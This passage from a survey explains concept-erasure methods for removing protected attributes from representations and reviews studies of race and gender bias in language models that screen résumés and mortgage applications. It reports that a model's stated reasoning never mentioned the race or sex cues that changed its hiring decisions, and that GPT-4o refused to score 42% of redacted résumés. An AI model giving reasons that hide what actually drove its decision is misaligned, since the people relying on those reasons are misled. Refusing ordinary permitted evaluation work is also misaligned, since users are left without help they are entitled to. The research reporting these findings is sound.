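where Ẑ(x) is the best linear guess of Z from x and R² is the share of the variance in Z that it explains. As in the ratings example, the average guess for women exceeds the average guess for men by R². Dividing by R² therefore removes exactly the difference between the means. The eraser needs Z when someone fits it, but not when it processes a new applicant.

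The table compares the methods on the four applicants. The orthogonal projection deletes the direction in which the means differ, which here is the test score.

| Applicant | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Second man | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
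| First woman | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Second woman | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | – | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

LEACE replaces each test score with the score that the work sample would predict. This achieves linear guardedness with half the squared change of the orthogonal projection. One round of INLP changes the vectors even less, but does not achieve linear guardedness.

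### How LEACE relates to the covariance constraint

With a bound of zero, Zafar and colleagues' constraint requires θ·s = 0, where s is the vector of covariances between the features and the protected attribute. This restricts the weights θ of one classifier. LEACE instead changes the feature vectors so that s is zero. Every linear classifier that uses the changed vectors then satisfies the constraint, no matter who trains it or what it predicts.

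For linear classifiers, the two methods permit the same decision rules. If the eraser is r(x) = Mx + b, a classifier with weights θ on the erased vectors gives the same scores, up to a constant, as one with weights Mᵀθ on the original vectors. Those weights are at right angles to s, because Mᵀθ·s = θ·Ms = 0. Conversely, every weight vector at right angles to s has this form, because LEACE removes only one dimension when there are two groups. In the four-person example, both methods permit only rules based on the work sample.

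The choice between LEACE and the orthogonal projection makes no difference to a new linear classifier trained without a penalty on large weights. The size of the change to the vectors matters when an existing network must keep using them, or when the new classifier is nonlinear or penalizes large weights. The practical advantage of erasure is that an organization can do it once and share the vectors with people who never see Z.

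Because of this equivalence, LEACE also shares the constraint's main weakness. Belrose and colleagues list statistical parity for every linear classifier as another condition equivalent to linear guardedness, but this can be true only of average scores. LEACE would not change the scores in the first example with eight applicants, although the firm invites one man and three women.

### Nonlinear predictors and the cost of stopping them

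Suppose men's vectors lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women's near (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. Both groups average (0, 0), so X linearly guards sex and LEACE has nothing to remove. But the product of a vector's two coordinates is positive for men and negative for women, so a small neural network can easily learn to tell them apart.

Neural networks' ability to recover attributes that LEACE has hidden from linear attackers is a serious problem on real data. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to vectors that four image models produced from CelebA, a set of 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces. They used 85 pairs of labels, such as smiling and high cheekbones, treating one as the task and the other as the attribute to erase. On new photos, linear attackers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending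 on the image model, while neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

To stop every attacker, an eraser must make the whole distribution of X the same in each group. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection that does this. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the difference between two groups with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the groups' averages after each vector is mapped to a very long list of nonlinear features. With a suitable choice of features, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the attribute but also more of the other information. Because the procedure only approximately equalizes the groups' averages in the original space, a second version applies a LEACE projection first.

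Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, uses a related measure of dependence called HSIC, which sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the vector X and smooth functions of Z. Again, given suitable functions, the sum is zero only if X and Z are independent. Obliviator repeats two steps. It first trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and Z while keeping the HSIC high between its output and the original vectors and, if available, the task labels. It then takes the functions of the encoder's output that have no covariance with Z and keeps those most strongly related to the information worth preserving.

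With vectors from fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT, the best earlier methods still let attackers guess the protected attribute with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on three datasets. Obliviator reduced that accuracy to about chance. On ordinary BERT vectors of biographies, it took 22 seconds to reduce the accuracy of gender guesses from 99% to 70%, and another 460 seconds to reduce it to chance.

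How much accuracy is lost by erasing an attribute depends on how strongly the task and the attribute are related. Akbari and colleagues tested this on tweets labeled happy or sad, using as the attribute whether a tweet was in African American or Standard American English. This attribute is labeled race in the dataset, although nobody asked the writers about their race. They varied the share of happy tweets in African American English and gave sad tweets the reverse share. They then erased the attribute until attackers guessed it with 55% accuracy.

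| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy, before | Sentiment accuracy, after | Gap in predictions, before (points) | Gap in predictions, after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 22.7 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 31.1 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 37.5 | 6.7 |

Erasure reduced performance by less than one point when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, and by almost 15 points when they were strongly related. Akbari and colleagues suggest that a skewed sample biases the estimate of the dependence. Some of the loss would be unavoidable if the test tweets had the same skew. In the last row, 80% of one group's tweets and 20% of the other's are happy, so predictions that label the same share of each group happy must be wrong for at least 30% of tweets.

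*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a simpler and less demanding method. An encoder compresses the vector into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the original vector from the code and Z together. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the code and Z. Because the decoder receives Z separately, the code needs to contain only the other information required for reconstruction.

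Simai and colleagues tested their method, which needs no occupation labels, on the Bias in Bios data, trying to remove gender while keeping the information that predicts occupation. With BERT vectors, when attackers' accuracy on gender was down to about 56%, close to chance, a classifier still predicted occupation with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator's occupation accuracy was about 61% with occupation labels and 56% without them. With vectors from a small Llama model, Simai and colleagues' method kept occupation accuracy at about 81%, compared with 66% to 74% for Obliviator, but attackers still guessed gender with 63% accuracy.

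Occupation alone predicts gender with about 63% accuracy on these data, so the Llama vectors may reveal little else about gender. Lowering accuracy below 63% requires removing some information about occupation, which must make some occupation predictions worse. Akbari and colleagues found that erasure harms occupation predictions less with more capable language models, and suggest that the harm reflects how a model arranges information and not necessarily a real link between gender and occupation. This can be only part of the explanation, because men and women in the dataset do have different occupations.

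Simai and colleagues also prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of Z, the code retains all the information in X that does not concern Z. The proof assumes that this other information is independent of Z. They call this assumption idealized, and it fails when occupations differ by sex, but in their simulations small departures from it caused only small losses. The proof does not guarantee that training will achieve perfect reconstruction or a code independent of Z.

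### Leaks through a classifier with several classes

Ravfogel and colleagues show that the safety of a linear classifier trained on guarded vectors depends on how many classes it predicts, even though it can only combine the vectors' components linearly.

For yes-or-no decisions, a linear version of the earlier bound based on balanced error holds. If the groups are the same size and no linear classifier can predict Z with accuracy more than ε above 50%, then any linear classifier's selection rates for the two groups differ by at most 2ε.

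This condition concerns accuracy, which LEACE does not control. A linear rule guesses sex correctly for six of the eight applicants, so ε is 25 points. The bound therefore allows a gap of 50 points, which equals the gap in the applicants' invitation rates.

The bound no longer applies when there are more than two classes. In the earlier example of vectors near four corners, a recruiter's software could sort applicants into four kinds of job, one for each corner. A standard classifier computes a linear score for each job and picks the job with the highest score. Each score has the same average for men and women, but the job with the highest score reveals the applicant's corner, so two of the jobs are assigned only to men and the other two only to women.

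Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a classifier's predictions could still reveal gender after linear erasure, using BERT vectors of the Bias in Bios biographies. They erased gender with R-LACE, which trains a projection against a linear adversary, and then searched for a classifier whose predicted classes would reveal gender as well as possible. With four to eight classes, the predicted classes revealed gender almost perfectly.

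This is a worst case, because the classes no longer had anything to do with occupations. Classifiers that distinguished between two real occupations leaked little. A company that uses guarded vectors to sort people into many categories therefore has reason to test its own categories, but should not assume they will leak this much.

### When the task and the attribute are associated

Linear and nonlinear erasers are usually designed to hide Z across the whole population. Someone may also want to hide Z among people with the same outcome, but He and colleagues prove that an eraser often cannot do both.

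Take any linear score and suppose that it reveals nothing extra about Z, in the sense that its average is g₁ for everyone with Y = 1 and g₀ for everyone with Y = 0, regardless of group. If π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two groups with Y = 1, each group's average score is g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀), with its own π. The difference between the groups is therefore

(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness in the whole population requires a linear score to have the same mean in both groups. Suppose the mean score within each outcome class is also the same in both groups. If the outcome is more common in one group, the two outcome classes must then have equal mean scores, so the score contains no linear signal about the task. Any score that keeps such a signal must differ on average between the groups within at least one outcome class. This is the linear version of the conflict between independence and equalized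 odds. The same conflict applies to nonlinear erasers that achieve full independence.

He and colleagues tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. In their scenario, the hospital wants to share vectors of the images so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have a chest tube, since that discloses their treatment. Chest tubes and pneumothorax are closely linked. About 88% of patients with a tube had a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

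Suppose a score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for those without. To equalize the average scores of patients with and without tubes, an eraser has to lower the scores of those with tubes by 0.77 relative to the others. Patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube then average 0.23, only slightly above the average of 0 for patients with neither. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a low score now suggests a tube.

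The table shows the results for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. TC-LEACE is He and colleagues' own method, described below.

| AUC | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
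| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE made the linear classifier for pneumothorax much worse, mainly for patients who also had a tube, as expected from the argument. The AUC for distinguishing patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube from patients with neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. For patients with a pneumothorax but no tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81.

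Among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers could still predict from the erased vectors who has a tube, with an AUC of 0.771. Two common checks would not detect this. In the first, a linear classifier is trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser, where LEACE guarantees an AUC of exactly 0.5. The second compares the attack's overall AUC of 0.804 with the 0.886 achieved by guessing from the diagnosis alone. Because the attack's AUC is lower, the erased vectors seem to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

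TC-LEACE removes only the covariance between X and Z within each outcome class, which takes at most two directions, and leaves the part that comes from the outcome itself. It applies the same map to every patient, so it needs neither Y nor Z for new ones. It removed about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed about the same as with LEACE. Neither method stopped nonlinear attackers.

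Another proposed method for protecting X-ray vectors regresses them on the protected attribute, here whether the patient has a tube, and subtracts the fitted part. This removes the whole average difference between patients with and without tubes, including the part due to their diagnoses, so it creates a new difference between the two groups among patients with the same diagnosis. As a result, neural-network attackers detected tubes better than they did from the original vectors, with AUC within each diagnosis rising by 0.07 to 0.14.

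The evidence on faces is similar but weaker, because most of the 85 pairs were only loosely associated. After LEACE, attackers reached an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 among photos with the same task label, keeping over 90% of their original advantage over chance. TC-LEACE reduced the damage from erasure by about two thirds for the most strongly associated third of the pairs. Across all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The X-ray study covers only one hospital and one pair of labels, and each round of testing included just 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

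### How to audit an erased representation

He and colleagues' recommendations, together with the other failures, suggest the following procedure.

1. **Choose the target.** A firm that wants equal selection rates needs to hide Z in the population as a whole and must accept some leakage within outcome classes. A hospital that shares vectors for one diagnosis has more reason to hide Z among patients with the same diagnosis.
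2. **Separate the data.** Fit the eraser on one set of people, train the attackers on a second and test them on a third, keeping all the records of any one person in the same set. The eraser's guarantee covers only the first set. For n people with vectors of d numbers, He and colleagues give a rough upper estimate of the AUC that a linear attacker could reach on new people, where Φ is the normal distribution function and q is the share of one group:

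   Φ(√((d − 1)/(2nq(1 − q)))).

With 768 numbers, 10,000 people and equal groups, this is about 0.65. With 100,000 people, it is about 0.55. An audit should use several attackers. Akbari and colleagues train neural networks from three random starting points and support vector machines with seven settings, then report the highest accuracy. If every attacker fails, the auditor can reduce the number of dimensions and try again. The audit should include linear attackers too, to test whether the linear guarantee carries over to new data. Attackers should receive Y as well as X, and the auditor should report each outcome class separately, because an average can hide a class in which the attack works. The auditor should also shuffle Z within each class and repeat the attack to see what chance alone can produce. On the X-rays, attackers with shuffled labels sometimes reached an AUC of almost 0.58.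 Another useful comparison is how well Y alone predicts Z, which for yes-or-no outcomes is an AUC of ½ + |π₁ − π₀|/2. If an attack on X does better than this, the vectors reveal more than the outcome does. They may still reveal more if the attack does worse, as the X-rays show. Finally, the auditor should test the classifier that will use the vectors, measuring its accuracy and its selection rates for each group on new people. If it has more than two classes, the auditor should also train a model to guess Z from the predicted class.

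## Independence from protected features in large language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can screen job applicants without being trained on past hires. An employer pastes in a résumé and asks whether to interview the person. The résumé has no column for sex to delete, and, as with the online biographies, the name is only one of many cues to the applicant's sex. There is also no fixed table of word vectors to correct, because a word's vector depends on its context.

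Researchers first adapted the methods they had used on embeddings, and much of this early work dealt only with gender. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) compared five ways of debiasing the language models of the time, including further training on text with the gendered words swapped. Debiasing tended to make the models worse at predicting text. Recent studies mostly measure a model's decisions. An employer who wants those decisions not to depend on sex or race can remove cues from the text, instruct the model to ignore them, or edit the model's internal vectors.

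### A hiring test with realistic context

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared anti-bias instructions with edits to a model's internals. They gave models 111 real information technology résumés, changed only the candidate's name to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Each prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions.

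With short prompts like those in earlier studies, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about two percentage points or less in the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever gaps appeared, they favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

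Removing the phrases in praise of diversity from Meta's description left the gaps about the same, so those phrases probably don't explain the direction of the gaps. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A test with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave with another.

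### How to run a paired test

Economists have long sent employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposed testing language models the same way and found moderate race and gender disparities.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a large version. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. Most pairs got the same answer twice, which reveals nothing about direction. GPT-3.5 called back only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce so uneven a split:

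(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The formula treats the pairs as independent, but Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, so they also resampled whole postings. The resampling did not change their conclusions.

A tester needs many names for each group, because a single name may also suggest age, class or nationality. It also helps to submit some identical pairs, to measure how often scores differ when the prompts don't. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found that identical prompts received different scores 17% of the time, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

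### Removing names and other cues

Hoffstedde and colleagues converted 60 résumés to a standard Japanese format, gave each one twelve male and twelve female names, and had five models score them from 1 to 10. Women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then replaced the names with a placeholder. GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications, but in the other four models, which the researchers could compare, redaction removed 0.135 of a 0.139-point advantage. The name was the only difference within each pair, so the redacted versions were identical and the gap had to disappear. The result therefore shows that the name caused the gap, but not that redaction would hide sex in real résumés.

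In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women of four ethnic groups. From these additions alone, models inferred ethnicity with F-scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with F-scores of 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash did with fewer cues.

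| Cues in the résumé | Ethnicity (F-score) | Gender (F-score) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Deleting languages would hide ethnicity in this test, but languages are a qualification for some jobs. Gender is harder to hide because several weak cues add up, as in the earlier example of 25 features.

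The additions also affected decisions. When 18 models compared each version with the same résumé without additions, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually came first and Indian applicants last. The ranking was similar in male- and female-dominated occupations, and the version with Chinese languages won most often even when language was the only difference. Useful skills therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, although Tan and colleagues accept that a robotics club might suggest one. They deliberately chose stereotyped cues, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less about an applicant's ethnicity and gender.

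Evidence from less contrived text is mixed. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) used letters for applicants to a medical residency program and changed all names and pronouns to female ones. Models still identified the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy, and with 60% after the researchers masked the words most indicative of gender. Accuracy depends on the share of women among the applicants, and an F-score that weights both sexes equally was only 57% before the masking. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) studied German résumés written by language models and found that gender remained easy to recover after anonymization and gender-neutral rewording, but ethnicity did not. Ordinary words such as "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented) were among the clues to gender.

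Loan files resemble tables, so some cues are easy to delete. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small models 8,373 real mortgage applications without the applicant's race. Each application appeared once with its actual neighborhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with a mostly white neighborhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt stated the neighborhood's minority share and relative income. Three of the models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications with the actual neighborhood and 34.0% with the mostly white one.

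Deleting those two fields would have made the versions identical, although a real file would still contain the property's address. The prompts also lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at nearly the same rate but gave more reasons when it denied the minority-neighborhood version, a difference that approval and denial rates alone would not show. In New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for denials in Hispanic neighborhoods and 2.6 in white ones.

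### Telling the model to ignore the attribute

The gaps Karvonen and Marks found appeared even though every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording of their instruction, which told models to disregard the candidate's name and gender and not to infer gender from the name. With it, the average advantage for women's names fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance.

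Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions. Telling the models that neighborhood demographics must not influence the decision cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1. A general request for fair decisions raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 and made its reasons vaguer. Among applications from Black neighborhoods in Illinois that Qwen denied in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 68% of the originals and 42% of the white-neighborhood versions. Agarwal and colleagues caution that they did not use the message format each model was trained on, which could have changed how much the instructions influenced the models.

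An instruction can also equalize a model's decisions by making it accept or reject almost everyone, which makes the decisions useless. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented applicants to universities and jobs. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, measures how much the decisions for one applicant vary across Asian, Black, Latino and white names. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score in admissions from 13.5 to 19.6. Telling it that ignoring demographics was "very very very very" important lowered the score to 0.1, but only because it then rejected almost everyone. Llama responded to most of the instructions by accepting almost everyone.

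Asking a model for reasons is no more dependable. In Tan and colleagues' comparisons, it raised the average difference between the best- and worst-treated groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points, although the difference shrank for some models. The reasons also seldom reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

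*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such cases. One language model proposes cues that might matter and edits applications to add or remove each one. The program flags a cue if it significantly changes the tested model's decisions and the model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, the program flagged gaps of about 3 to 5 percentage points in favor of women and Black candidates. It also found a cue the researchers had not specified in advance. One model, QwQ-32B, accepted candidates 4 percentage points more often when their résumés showed more ability in Spanish.

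### Editing the model's internal vectors

Karvonen and Marks's alternative to instructions resembles hard debiasing, but acts on the vectors that the model computes while it reads. At each layer of the model, they average the vectors from texts that suggest one group and from texts that suggest the other. The difference between the averages, after division by each coordinate's standard deviation, gives a direction u of length one. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average components along u. The edit replaces every vector v with

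v − (v·u − b)u.

If the groups average 3 and 1 along the direction u, the edit gives every vector a component of 2 along u. Hard debiasing would set that component to 0, but in early trials this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The edit applies at every layer and to every token (a word or part of a word).

In the realistic prompts, this reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. The directions came from invented scenarios rather than the résumés, so they carried over to new text. They also worked for a cue other than names. On anonymized résumés, the models had favored members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, and the same edit removed most of that advantage.

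The intervention lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, it changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points.

These results concern decisions and do not guarantee linear guardedness. After dividing by the standard deviations, u generally no longer points along the line between the two groups' means, so the means can still differ after the edit. A user also needs access to the model's internal vectors, which companies that sell a model only as an online service do not provide.

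Nguyen and Tan had less success with a different edit. They searched for a subspace (a set of directions) in which copying one applicant's values into another applicant's vector would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. For Gemma, the subspace that worked best had 500 of the vector's 2,048 dimensions. Replacing each applicant's values in it with the average across races lowered Gemma's bias score by 37% to 57%. The subspace found using admissions decisions also helped in hiring, but rewording the admissions prompt or stating the applicant's race could make the edit fail. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, and either difference might explain why their edit generalized better.

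A model can still distinguish between groups internally when the gap in its decisions is small. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction for expertise inside several models and showed that moving their internal vectors along it changed their hiring decisions. These vectors often distinguished between groups more than the models' decisions suggested.

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

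Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 (2023) favored white and male names. Each of the 13 later models showed either no significant racial gap or one in favor of Black names, and most favored female names. GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved toward neutrality. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it.

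In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for men in newer models too. They made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave higher estimates for the men's versions.

| Study | Decision and cue | Who did better | Size of gap |
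|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Callback, names | White and male names | 2.1 and 1.9 points |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Callback, names | Black and female names, or neither | Up to 3.0 and 5.8 points |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview, names | Black and female candidates | Up to 12 points |
| Nguyen and Tan, Gemma 2B | Admission, names | White over Black applicants | 15 points |
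| Nguyen and Tan, Llama 3.2 3B | Hiring, names | Asian over white applicants | Over 25 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mortgage, neighborhood | White neighborhoods | Up to 20.6 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate, names and wording | Men | 1.0% to 2.8% of salary |

The year of release can't explain all of this, since Nguyen and Tan's two models also date from 2024. The direction of the gap can also vary within a single model. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favor of Black names in the callback study and the largest gap against minority neighborhoods in the mortgage study. A model may respond in opposite ways to different cues, such as a name in a job application and a stated minority percentage in a loan file.

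The salary result depends on wording as well as on gender. Keita and colleagues' male and female résumés differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions such as "technical lead" and "people manager". They tested the two kinds of change separately on 300 résumés, using four models, each in the roles of recruiter and senior personnel expert. Changing only the name, title and pronouns significantly raised the estimate for men in four of the eight combinations of model and role, while changing only the descriptions raised it in all eight. Salary estimates may also differ from interview decisions because they are partly forecasts. A model could favour a woman for an interview and still predict a lower salary for her, since women are paid less on average.

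### Why a paired test does not measure independence

A paired test measures the effect of changing one cue, such as a name, while everything else stays the same, but independence also depends on how real men's and women's résumés differ. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm whose model invites everyone who mentions leading a team, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women mention it. Changing the names doesn't change the model's decisions, so the paired test finds no gap, even though the women's invitation rate is only 67% of the men's. If the model also invited 20 more women because of their names, the rates would be equal, but the paired test would find a gap.

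For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated about 60,900 résumés in which education, experience, names and addresses vary with sex and race as they do in US population statistics. They then split the effect of sex or race on a model's score into an indirect effect through education and experience, an indirect effect through names and addresses, and the remaining direct effect. In 6 of 120 tests, the overall effect was close to zero because the direct and indirect effects nearly canceled out.

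They also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests in which the résumés did not state the attribute. This is puzzling, because a model that sees only the résumé can respond to an attribute such as sex only through what the résumé contains. A likely reason is that the researchers merged variables with many values into broader categories. If they did this with names, anything a specific name reveals about the attribute beyond what its category reveals would be counted as a direct effect. The 49 cases are still evidence that models respond to cues for the attribute, but not that the attribute affects their predictions without those cues.

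Records of real applicants allow a direct check of independence. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. The vendor's models are not language models. They score how applicants play online games, and the vendor tries to remove bias from each model. The models do not take names as input, so a paired test that swaps names could not be used on them.

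Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%, which passes the 80% rule. But among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 80% that was statistically significant. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The overall ratio doesn't reveal these disparities because Black applicants did better in other positions. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the true extent of the disparities is uncertain.

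Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure selection rates separately for each position. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* proposes a legal test that would presume discrimination when the mutual information between a system's classifications and a protected trait exceeds a set threshold. This test would also need to be applied to each position separately, because an auditor who computed the mutual information across all of pymetrics' positions together could miss the gaps within them.
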